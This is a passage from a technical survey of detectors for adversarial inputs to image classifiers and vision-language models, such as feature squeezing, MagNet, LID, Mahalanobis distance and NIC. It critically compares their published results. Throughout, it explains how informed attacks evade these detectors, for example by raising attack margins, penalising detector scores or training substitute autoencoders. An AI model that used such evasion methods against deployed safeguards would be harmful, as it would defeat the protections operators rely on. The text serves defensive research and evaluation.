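A detector can also keep the network fixed and alter the input. The alteration should be one that makes no difference to the correct label, such as a slight blur or a little random noise. A photograph of a cat with slightly fewer colours is still a photograph of a cat, so a large change in the network's answer is suspicious. If $T$ is the alteration and $D$ measures the difference between two answers, the score is

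$$s(x) = D\big(F(x),\, F(T(x))\big)$$

where $F(x)$ can be the label, the class probabilities or the logits. Most detectors of this kind need only the network's outputs, and none of them needs a stock of mutants.

### Random changes and label counts

Wang and colleagues built nMutant (2018) before they tried mutating the network. It makes many slightly altered copies of an image and counts how many the network labels differently from the original. The alterations imitate changes seen in real photographs, such as different lighting or an object blocking part of the view. A setting called the step size controls their strength.

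The table shows the average share of copies whose label changed on MNIST, with 1,000 copies of each image and up to 500 images per group.

| Inputs | Step size 1 | Step size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13% | 6.31% |
| FGSM | 4.86% | 19.34% |
| Black-box | 5.98% | 17.05% |
| JSMA | 6.85% | 21.55% |
| C&W | 10.41% | 27.07% |
| Mislabelled, no attack | 3.68% | 14.47% |

At step size 1, attacked images change label at least 37 times as often as normal ones. The ratio falls to about 3 or 4 at step size 10, much as it fell with higher mutation rates. C&W inputs are the most fragile when the input is altered, as we would expect if they lie closest to the decision boundary. But they were the least fragile on MNIST when the network was mutated, so the two methods don't measure quite the same thing.

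CIFAR-10 is harder. At step size 1, attacked images changed label in 54% to 69% of altered copies on average, but the upper confidence limit on the average for normal images was already 24%, so the alterations clearly disrupted the network's classification of normal images too.

nMutant uses the sequential test, with a threshold just above the upper limit for normal images. At the most sensitive setting on MNIST, it detected 97% of C&W inputs, 95% of JSMA, 81% of FGSM and 79% of black-box inputs, with 3.6% false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it detected between 57% and 77%, with 2% false alarms.

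The published test settings can't have produced these detection rates. We calculate that clearing an MNIST image whose label never changes would take over 4,300 copies at the most sensitive setting. The detector was limited to 2,000 copies, yet it cleared normal images after 132 on average. The program must have used a looser stopping rule, so the label change rates in the table are better evidence for the method than the detection rates.

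### Sampling around the boundary

The best distance from the image to sample depends on how deep the image lies in the wrong class, which the defender doesn't know. In Raj, Pullum and colleagues' *SATYA* (2017), random points at a distance of 50 revealed the correct label for only 5.7% of DeepFool images on CaffeNet, a classifier of ordinary photographs. The figure rose to 92.6% at a distance of 500, then fell to 64.1% at 5,000, because points stay inside the wrong class if they are too close and reach unrelated classes if they are too far away.

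SATYA avoids this problem by sampling around a point on the boundary. It takes the network's top two labels for the image, then follows the gradient until the second label overtakes the first. A binary search finds the point where the two labels meet, and SATYA samples random points at a fixed distance from it. If the network gives most of these points the second label, SATYA assigns that label to the image. Otherwise it keeps the first. The method assumes that adversarial inputs lie in a small region, so that most of the space around the region's edge belongs to the correct class.

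With the published settings, the sequential test stops sampling when one answer is 115 samples ahead of the other, or after 2,000 samples.

Raj and colleagues tested SATYA on 50,000 DeepFool images for each of two networks. It recovered the correct label for 95.8% of the images on CaffeNet and 97.4% on GoogLeNet. They report a false alarm rate below 2%, but that figure is the net loss of accuracy on unaltered images. SATYA changed the labels of 4.9% of the images that CaffeNet had classified correctly and 1.4% of those that GoogLeNet had. On CaffeNet, it partly offset this loss by correcting some of the network's mistakes.

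DeepFool is a favourable test for SATYA because it stops at the first wrong label, which usually leaves the correct label as the runner-up. An attacker could instead make a second wrong label the runner-up, and SATYA would then choose between two wrong labels.

### Feature squeezing

Random sampling takes many passes through the network. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) instead uses two or three fixed alterations, each of which removes detail the network shouldn't need.

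One alteration reduces the number of shades. With $i$ bits per colour value, it multiplies each value by $2^i - 1$, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by $2^i - 1$. At one bit, every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes black or white, so adding 0.3 to a pixel at 0.1 has no effect. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes the isolated bright or dark pixels that JSMA creates. A third alteration, for colour photographs, averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

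The score is the largest difference between the class probabilities before and after any of these alterations:

$$s(x) = \max_j \big\|F(x) - F(T_j(x))\big\|_1$$

The score runs from 0 to 2. If the network gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and smoothing changes them to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Xu and colleagues used a set of normal images to choose the threshold, so that no more than 5% of them would score above it. This gave thresholds of 0.0029 for MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white already, and 1.14 for CIFAR-10.

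The detector caught 98.2% of adversarial inputs on MNIST with 4.0% false alarms, and 84.5% on CIFAR-10 with 4.9% false alarms. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it caught 85.9% with 8.3% false alarms. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between attacks. The CIFAR-10 results are below. BIM is an earlier version of PGD without the random start.

| Attack | Detected on CIFAR-10 |
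|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% |
| BIM | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% |
| JSMA, two choices of target | 83.7% and 88.5% |
| C&W, three distances and two choices of target | 98.1% to 100% |

The detector did best against C&W, which is usually ranked the strongest attack because it makes the smallest changes, and worst against FGSM, the simplest. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing removes small changes well but not the larger ones that FGSM and BIM make. Each attack contributed only about 50 images to this test, so differences of a few points mean little.

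### Getting past feature squeezing

An attacker can get past feature squeezing without knowing about it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran C&W with larger values of $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. They also ran EAD, a version of C&W that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Neither attack used any information about the detector. The table gives the share of 100 images for which the untargeted attack succeeded against the defended network.

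| Dataset | $\kappa$ | C&W success | EAD success | C&W average $L_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 24% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 80% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 95% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 97% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 46% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 94% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 2.83 |

Xu and colleagues used $\kappa = 10$, so their high detection rates for C&W depended heavily on that choice. The higher margins require larger changes to the input. On MNIST, the distance of 3.59 is about what an informed attacker needed against dropout, a distance that Carlini and Wagner judged close to visible. Sharma and Chen, however, describe the distortion as minimal.

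Warren He and colleagues (2017) designed an attack against feature squeezing. It adds a penalty to the C&W objective for any difference between the network's outputs before and after squeezing. Rounding to fewer shades has no useful gradient, so the attack restarts several times from random points and keeps any result that survives the rounding. According to Xu and colleagues, it succeeded every time against an earlier configuration of feature squeezing with a threshold of about 0.31.

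Xu and colleagues then ran the attack on their final MNIST detector, with its threshold of 0.0029. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images, and the two targeted versions on 44% and 24%. Many of the resulting images looked obviously wrong. When they clipped every pixel change to 0.3, success fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and zero for both targeted versions.

That last result is weaker than it looks. The attack searched without limiting how much each pixel could change, and clipping its output afterwards can easily undo a solution that depended on a few large changes. An attacker who applied the limit throughout the search might do much better.

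Xu and colleagues also tried randomising the cutoff between black and white, which reduced the untargeted success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised the rate to 46.5%, but with an average $L_2$ distance of 3.63, compared with 2.80 for the attack on the fixed cutoff.

### Rebuilding the input

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, use a trained network to alter the image. An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. If it has seen only normal images in training, it should reproduce those well and adversarial ones badly. MagNet's basic score is the reconstruction error:

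$$s(x) = \|x - AE(x)\|_2$$

For CIFAR-10, MagNet also compares the classifier's probabilities for the original and reconstructed images, after softening them to make small differences easier to see. If an image passes these checks, the classifier receives the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original. As *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, the detector deals with large adversarial changes, and the reconstruction should remove any small ones that remain.

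Xu and colleagues compared MagNet's detectors with feature squeezing at equal false alarm rates, and each method did better on one of the two datasets. On MNIST, with 0.40% false alarms, MagNet caught 95.6% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, with 1.28% false alarms, MagNet caught 50.5% and feature squeezing caught 61.9%. The CIFAR-10 figures show how much detection suffers when an operator can tolerate only about one false alarm in a hundred.

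These tests used attackers unaware of MagNet. Even in that setting, MagNet is less effective against EAD than against C&W, according to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018).

Meng and Chen didn't claim that MagNet would stop an attacker with full knowledge of it. When they ran C&W directly against the reconstruction step, every resulting input fooled MagNet. They therefore trained several autoencoders and chose one at random for each input, hoping that an attacker without the autoencoders' weights couldn't fool them all. In their test, this raised the classifier's accuracy from zero to 80%.

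Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated this version without access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and searched for a single change that worked against all of them. The search used the C&W objective with a penalty for triggering the detectors, summed over all 32 autoencoders. They made their detectors stricter than the defender's, flagging 1% of normal images instead of 0.1%, to allow for differences between their autoencoders and the defender's.

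The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, but it needed larger changes than attacks on the undefended networks. The average $L_2$ distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST (about 37%) and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 (50%). The increase on CIFAR-10 is modest in absolute terms because both distances are tiny.

Reconstructing an input can enlarge the adversarial change. Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, which uses an image generator to remove such changes before classification. They found inputs that the generator moved further from the original images, from an average distance of 4.3 to 5.8.

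Researchers now also rebuild inputs with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The defender adds enough noise to mask a small adversarial change, then runs the model to recover a clean image. A detector can compare the network's answers on the original and rebuilt images. The added noise makes each reconstruction slightly different, so an attacker has to find a change that works on average, but attackers already face this problem with dropout. Removing the noise can also take many passes through a large model for each input.

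### Noise and the logits

Counting label changes misses changes in the logits that leave the label the same. Suppose an attacker makes the logit for "dog" 6 points higher than the logit for "cat", and random noise reduces that lead to 1. The label is still "dog", but the same noise might reduce the lead by only half a point for a real photograph of a dog.

*The Odds are Odd*, by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, uses this difference. The detector makes several noisy copies of the input and calculates how the gap between the predicted class $y$ and every other class $z$ changes on average. Normal images also react to noise, and by different amounts for different pairs of classes, so the detector compares the change with what is usual for images of class $y$:

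$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(Z_z - Z_y)(x+\eta) - (Z_z - Z_y)(x)\big] - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise, and $\mu_{y,z}$ and $\sigma_{y,z}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same change for normal images. The detector flags the input if the result exceeds the threshold for any class $z$. It also uses that class as its estimate of the correct label, because noise tends to push an adversarial input back towards its original class.

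In principle, this test can catch high-confidence inputs whose labels stay the same when noise is added. But an attacker who knows about the test can aim for normal-looking logits as well as a wrong label. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes an attack that combines PGD with a custom objective to expose flaws in the test, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) presents another attack designed to bypass it. *The Odds are Odd* had also used PGD, so the new objective mattered more than the choice of attack method.

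### Combining noise with a counter-attack

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* adds a second condition to make such evasion harder. The detector measures how much the model's output changes when random noise is added to the input, and how many gradient steps it takes to push the input into another class. It flags the input if either number is too high.

The second check flags inputs that are hard to attack, because a deliberate attack can change the predicted class of a real image in few steps. An ordinary adversarial input fails the noise check. The attacker can fix this by moving the input deeper into the wrong class, but it should then take more steps to move it out again, so the input fails the second check. To pass both, the attacker needs an input that, like a real image, is stable in nearly all directions and unstable in a few.

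The defence works only if no misclassified input close to the image under attack passes both checks. Real images of the wrong class pass both, so the two conditions are compatible, but the argument doesn't show how much an attacker would have to change the image to meet them. A later study that attacked many defences also bypassed this one.

Other detectors draw the opposite conclusion from a counter-attack and flag inputs whose labels change too easily. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes several. A²D, short for "attack as defense", attacks each incoming image and counts the iterations needed to change its label. It raises an alarm if the count is closer to those of known adversarial inputs than to those of normal ones. Attackdist instead uses the size of the change to the image.

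The two approaches can both make sense because they measure different things. An adversarial input just past the boundary is a tiny step from its original class, so A²D can easily change its label. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* instead uses the distance to a randomly chosen third class, and the adversarial input may be no closer to that class than a real image is. An attacker who knows about A²D could continue past the boundary until changing the label takes as many iterations as it does for a normal image. The two-sided test is meant to prevent this.

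### Correcting the label

Some systems need the correct label as well as an alarm. If someone has tampered with a stop sign, a self-driving car that rejects the image still has no instruction to stop. Morimoto and colleagues use a counter-attack to recover the original label after a separate detector has flagged the input. Their method pushes the input away from its current class until the label changes, then reports the new label. It needs no training and no limit on the size of the push.

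They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 successful adversarial inputs for each combination of dataset and seven untargeted attacks. It recovered the correct label for at least 91% of inputs in every combination. The change needed was often very small. For C&W on CIFAR-10, the attack had moved images by an average $L_2$ distance of 0.157, and the counter-attack moved them back across the boundary with a change of 0.0005. A denoising autoencoder of the kind MagNet uses recovered 73% of C&W inputs on CIFAR-10 and 46% of FGSM inputs, while the counter-attack recovered at least 99% of both.

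Targeted attacks are harder to reverse, because the nearest other class may not be the original one. On CIFAR-10, the method recovered 96% of labels when FGSM targeted the network's second choice, 27% when it targeted the third, and 12% when it targeted the fifth. These FGSM attacks made very large changes, with an average distance of about 6 for the third choice. Against C&W, which made much smaller changes, the method still recovered at least 84% of labels on CIFAR-10 when the attack targeted the fifth choice.

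The method also depends completely on the detector that runs before it. If the detector wrongly flags a normal image that the network labelled correctly, altering the image until its label changes will always produce a wrong label. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the system would mislabel one in twenty of the normal images that the network had labelled correctly.

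## Detectors that read a network's internal activations

As a network classifies an image, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A detector can read these activations while the network runs and compare them with those from normal images. Most such detectors need only one run of the network, so they require far less computation than running hundreds of mutants.

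### Activations that don't fit the label

Standard attacks change an image's pixels until the network's logits favour a wrong class. Their objectives don't require the activations in intermediate layers to match those for real images of that class. An altered image of a cat that the network confidently labels "dog" may therefore produce activations that no photograph of a dog does.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *NIC* with a small network. Images of class A activate neurons 1, 2 and 3 in one layer, then neurons 6 and 7 in the next. Images of class B activate neurons 2, 3 and 4, then 7 and 8. An altered image of class A might still activate neurons 1, 2 and 3 but then activate 7 and 8, which leads to the label B. Each layer's pattern is normal by itself, but the transition between the two layers is abnormal. An altered image of class B can instead follow the normal transition,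 activating exactly the neurons that B images usually do, but with such unusual strengths that the network outputs A.

These detectors rely on the attacker ignoring the network's internal activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate gradients for those activations as easily as for its logits, and can add a penalty for unusual activations to the attack's objective.

### Density and nearest neighbours

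Let $z(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer for input $x$, and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the same activations for $n$ normal reference images. The kernel density of $x$ is

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z_j\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A reference image adds almost 1 to the sum if its activations are nearly the same as the input's, and almost nothing if they are far away. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. A low density suggests that the input may be adversarial. Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed this score in 2017, together with dropout uncertainty, and took their reference images from the class that the network predicted. A cat image labelled "dog" should have a low density because few real dog images have similar activations.

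A simpler score is the average distance from $z(x)$ to its $k$ nearest reference images. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Xingjun Ma and colleagues applied to adversarial inputs in 2018, uses the same distances differently. It measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point on the sheet takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many. In $d$ dimensions the factor is $2^d$, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. With $r_1, \dots, r_k$ as the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours and $r_{max}$ as the largest of them, the usual estimate is

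$$\widehat{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\log(r_{max}/r_1) + \dots + \log(r_{max}/r_k)}$$

Suppose a point has four neighbours at distances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The four logarithms are 0.916, 0.511, 0.223 and 0. They add up to 1.65, so the estimate is 4/1.65, or about 2.4.

Now suppose that the point and its neighbours lie on a flat surface and an attack moves the point one unit straight up. By Pythagoras, the distances become 1.08, 1.17, 1.28 and 1.41. They are all larger but also more alike, because every neighbour is now at least one unit away.

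| Score | On the surface | One unit above it |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Kernel density, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| LID | 2.4 | 7.1 |

The usual geometric argument for all three scores is that normal activations lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons, and an attack pushes the input off that surface, making each score more suspicious. The scores don't always agree, though. If every distance were ten times as large, LID would stay the same, but the density would fall almost to zero.

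The LID detector makes a separate estimate for each layer and combines the estimates by logistic regression, which learns a weight for each layer from normal and adversarial examples. In an independent evaluation, Ma and colleagues found average detection rates of 93% on MNIST, 90% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet for attacks not designed to evade the detector. False alarm rates were relatively high. An informed attack later defeated LID, as Carlini and Wagner had already defeated kernel density.

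### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, although normal activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) addressed this by measuring the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(z(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z(x)-\mu_c)}$$

$\mu_c$ is the average activation list for training images of class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary around these averages. Suppose one activation typically varies by 1 within a class, another by 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. An input that differs from the class mean by 0.5 in only the first activation has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, while one that differs by 0.5 in only the second has a distance of 5.

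*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this weighting. The study examined CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings, and found that attacks shifted the embeddings disproportionately in the directions that normal images use least.

The covariance matrix can be hard to estimate because, for a layer with 512 neurons, it has 131,328 distinct entries. Some detectors therefore use a diagonal version, which keeps the 512 variances and ignores the correlations between neurons.

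### NIC: values and transitions

Ma and colleagues' detector, neural-network invariant checking (NIC), borrows its approach from software security. A running program can check that its variables have permitted values and that each instruction follows one of its expected predecessors. NIC makes similar checks on a network, but it has to learn what is permitted from normal images.

For the values, it fits a one-class support vector machine to each layer's activations. An ordinary support vector machine learns a boundary between two groups. The one-class version sees only normal examples and draws a boundary around them. With $f_l$ as the function that layer $l$ computes and $J$ as a measure of error, Ma and colleagues write the goal for layer $l$ as

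$$\min_w \sum_{x \in X_B} J\big(f_l \circ \cdots \circ f_1(x) \cdot w^{\top} - 1\big)$$

The sum runs over the normal images $X_B$, and the result should be close to 1 for each of them. A model that output 1 for every input would also meet this goal, so the method relies on the one-class machine to keep the accepted region small.

Transitions between consecutive layers are harder to model because a layer can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, 802,816 in one of the networks tested. NIC therefore summarises each layer $l$ as a list of class probabilities, $D_l(x)$. To get this list, it freezes the network up to layer $l$, adds a new softmax layer and trains only the new layer to predict the class. A second set of one-class machines then learns which pairs $(D_l(x), D_{l+1}(x))$ are normal, and each pair has only 20 numbers when there are ten classes.

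Ma and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs. For a picture of a bird, the prediction might be "bat" at an early layer that detects wings, then change to "bird" at the next layer. A change from "dog" to "bird" would be much less likely, so NIC would give it a low probability. A final one-class machine combines the results from all layers.

The two checks catch different attacks. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10, with a range where the attack used two choices of target.

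| Attack | Transitions only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 69% | 78% | 91% |
| C&W, $L_2$ | 89% | 82–88% | 96–100% |
| C&W, $L_0$ | 98–100% | 63–68% | 98–100% |
| JSMA | 94–100% | 58–62% | 94–100% |

The small changes that FGSM and BIM make to every pixel disturb the values in the first few layers. JSMA and the $L_0$ version of C&W change only a few pixels, so most values stay normal, but the few abnormal ones activate unexpected neurons in later layers.

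NIC's false alarm rate was about 4% on CIFAR-10 and at most 3.8% on MNIST, where it caught every gradient-based attack. On ImageNet, the rate ranged from 7.2% to 14.6%. The detector added less than 10% to the running time on the two small datasets and up to 28% on ImageNet. Each detection rate comes from only 100 adversarial images, and the attacks used the settings from Xu and colleagues' tests of feature squeezing. Sharma and Chen got past feature squeezing by raising the C&W margin above those settings, and NIC's results don't show whether it would withstand the same change.

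Ma and colleagues also designed an attack with full knowledge of NIC. They report that on MNIST, NIC made the attack need 1.4 times the average $L_2$ distortion and 1,200 times as long. The extra time is weak protection, since a one-second attack would take only 20 minutes. Some of it may also come from gradient masking, because NIC scales and rounds the activations at random before checking them, and rounding has no useful gradient. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, as others have done against similar defences.

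### Learning from attacks or from normal inputs alone

NIC learns only from normal images. Kernel density and Mahalanobis distance also need only normal images if the operator sets the threshold at a percentile of the normal scores. Other detectors need adversarial examples for training. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to an intermediate layer and trained it to separate normal from adversarial images. SafetyNet applies a two-class support vector machine to coarsely rounded activations from the later layers, and the LID detector uses logistic regression.

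A detector trained on attacks learns which signs matter, so it is often accurate on attacks of the same kind. But it may learn only the signs of those attacks. A detector trained only on FGSM could do well using just the activation values in the early layers. In NIC's results, activation values alone caught all FGSM inputs but only about 60% of JSMA inputs. An informed attacker can also search for inputs unlike any in the training set, where the detector's output is little more than a guess. Carlini and Wagner evaded the early trained detectors this way.

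A detector fitted to normal inputs doesn't rely on a list of known attacks that could become outdated, but it flags anything unusual, including harmless images from a new camera. It still depends partly on assumptions about attacks, because its designers have to choose the layers and constants such as $\sigma$ and $k$, and they usually keep the settings that catch the attacks they have tried.

Four detectors from 2026 use these ideas, and in each case the designers ran the tests themselves.

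### GeoDetect and vision-language models

GeoDetect applies kernel density, nearest-neighbour distance, LID and Mahalanobis distance to vision-language models. These models learn to place an image and its caption close together in a shared embedding space. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. ALBEF and TCL add a third, which fuses the two embeddings. Such a model can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

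Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compare each input with a random batch of normal images. Their Mahalanobis score uses a single mean for all normal images instead of one per class. Their LID estimate for CLIP uses the 100 nearest neighbours in a batch of 128, which is most of the batch, so the estimate is not very local.

They also prove that, on average, an adversarial embedding is farther from a random normal embedding than another normal embedding is. The proof assumes that the attack pushes adversarial embeddings as far as possible from the distribution of normal ones, and that they end up more than three times as far from the surface of normal data as any normal embedding. This may be true of an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but an informed attacker would try to keep them close to normal embeddings, so the theorem gives no guarantee against such an attacker.

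The standard attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255 and, when they also altered the text, one token. On a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on five classification datasets. With a threshold that caught 95% of attacks, the false alarm rate was at most 1.6%. The score did much worse on ALBEF when the attack targeted the fused embedding, which the score doesn't use. On ImageNet its AUROC was 0.52, and a threshold that caught 95% of attacks also flagged 94% of normal images. Mahalanobis distance did best there, with an AUROC of 0.81 and a false alarm rate of 65%.

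The informed attacker knew the model, the detector's score and the rule for setting its threshold, but not which normal images the detector would use for comparison. The attack subtracted a tenth of the detector's score from its own objective. The table gives the AUROC for matching images to captions on Flickr30k when the attack altered only the image.

| Model | Nearest neighbours: standard | Informed | LID: standard | Informed |
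|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Under this attack, the nearest-neighbour score fell to chance on two of the four models, and LID usually rated adversarial inputs as more normal than real ones on the second CLIP model. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust to the attack, which is hard to accept for the nearest-neighbour score or for LID on that model. Results were better on COCO, a larger set of captioned photographs, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 for nearest neighbours and 0.84 to 0.93 for LID. An operator can't tell from AUROC scores what false alarm rate to expect.

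The attack may also have been weak. It used one fixed weight for the detector's score, and when it targeted ALBEF's fused embedding on Flickr30k, LID's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.90. An attack designed to lower a detector's score shouldn't make detection easier. The informed tests on ALBEF used smaller comparison batches, which may explain part of the rise. Two of GeoDetect's designers, Sarah Erfani and James Bailey, also worked on the original LID detector, so this test of LID is not independent.

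### A second network that checks the first

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. If the classifier labels an input $\hat y$, the suspicion score is

$$A(x) = 1 - \pi_\phi(\hat y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\phi(\hat y \mid x)$ is the probability that the verifier gives to the same label. If the classifier says "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.05, the score is 0.95. Each predicted class has its own threshold, the 95th percentile of the scores of normal images with that label.

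Internal activations matter only during training. For every class, the method picks up to 256 activations in the classifier's later layers that best separate real members of the class from attacks aimed at it. Their typical values form the class's "signature". To train the verifier, the method takes an image with correct label $y$, chooses a wrong label $r$, and searches within 8/255 for the altered image $u$ that minimises

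$$\ell\big(f(u), r\big) - \ell\big(g(u), y\big) + 0.05\, G(u, r)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the verifier and $\ell$ the usual training loss. The first term pushes the classifier to output $r$, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct label. $G$ is small when the classifier's activations match the signature of $r$, so the third term disguises the attack in the activations too. The verifier then learns to label the altered image correctly. This is adversarial training applied to the verifier, so it doesn't change the deployed classifier's accuracy.

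The informed attacker had access to both networks and the decision rule, and optimised against all of them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked several simpler detectors directly, using each detector's own score. The table shows the share of successful adversarial images that each detector accepted. The verifier's false alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
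|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, PGD within 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, C&W-style within $L_2$ distance 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis, within 8/255 | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations, within 8/255 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

The simpler detectors were almost useless. On CIFAR-10 the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.006, so the altered images were nearly always closer to the normal average than real images were. The full version of the score, which includes correlations, might be harder to fool, but the result shows that an attacker can easily control internal activations by including them in the attack's objective.

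The verifier did much better, but it still accepted more than half of the attacks within 8/255. With a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of normal CIFAR-10 images, it caught 22% of PGD attacks. By comparison, attacks within the same limit turn right answers into wrong ones on only about one image in five for the adversarially trained classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues.

The $L_2$ results show the weakness of training a detector on attacks. The verifier, trained only on PGD within 8/255, missed about 95% of the C&W-style attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Those attacks could also change the images more, since an $L_2$ distance of 3.0 on a 32 × 32 colour image allows an average change of about 5% per colour value, compared with 3% for 8/255. STL-10 photographs are normally 96 × 96 pixels, and at that size the same distance allows less than 2%, which may be why the attack did worse there.

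Further tests suggest that the signatures contribute nothing to detection. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the verifier without them, its AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.79 to 0.83, and the share of attacks it accepted fell from 57% to 51%. The signatures mainly helped the verifier label normal images correctly. Detection depended on training the verifier against attacks on the verifier itself, and without that training it accepted 99.8% of attacks.

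### Moving a detector to a new network

A detector that reads activations works only with the network it was built for. After an upgrade, the new network's activations mean something different, even if the task is the same. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to keep most of the old detector in use.

One detector takes the activations from four stages of the network and compresses each stage into a list of 128 numbers. It treats the four lists as nodes in a small graph, uses the similarity between each pair as a link, and passes information along the links. A small final network turns the result into a probability that the input is adversarial. The detector is trained on normal images and PGD attacks within 8/255.

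To move it, GraphRectify freezes the graph and the final network. It trains only the part that compresses the new network's activations, together with a small correction. If $v^t$ is the list from one stage of the new network and $v^s$ the list from the matching stage of the old one, the corrected list is

$$\tilde v^t = v^t + 0.1 \tanh\big(R(v^t, v^s)\big)$$

$R$ is a small trained network, and the tanh keeps the correction to each number below 0.1. The old network must still run alongside the new one to supply $v^s$, which adds a full extra pass for every input.

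Without adaptation, the old detector had an AUROC of 0.30 on the new networks, worse than guessing. GraphRectify reached 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. These are averages over three datasets, three changes of network, five amounts of training data and four attacks. Adapting the old detector helped most on SVHN (0.938 against 0.819). With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, at 0.789 against 0.764.

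All four attacks had access to the new classifier and the detector, and could change each colour value by 8/255. They maximised the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss for the label "normal", with equal weights. The attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%, but they may not have been strong enough against the detector. GraphRectify's AUROC was 0.836 against FGSM, which takes a single step, and 0.912 against the attack with 100 steps, even though more steps should make evasion easier. This is probably because the classifier's loss keeps growing as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label, so a longer attack with fixed weights can keep increasing that loss instead of reducing the detector's.

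The results from *Learning to Verify* add to this doubt. Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked a logistic regression on activations that, like GraphRectify, had learned from examples of attacks, and it accepted at least 98% of adversarial images. Their verifier held up because it was trained against attacks on itself. GraphRectify is more complex than the logistic regression, but it has no such training.

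Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no false alarm rate for GraphRectify. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it classified 70.8% of inputs correctly as normal or adversarial. If the test had equal numbers of each, the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0%, with 42% of attacks caught, to 58%, with all of them caught.

### Testing a batch instead of a single input

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) collects a batch of recent inputs, rather than judging each one separately, and tests whether their activations follow the same distribution as those of a reference set of normal images. A difference too small to notice in one image can become clear across a batch of twenty.

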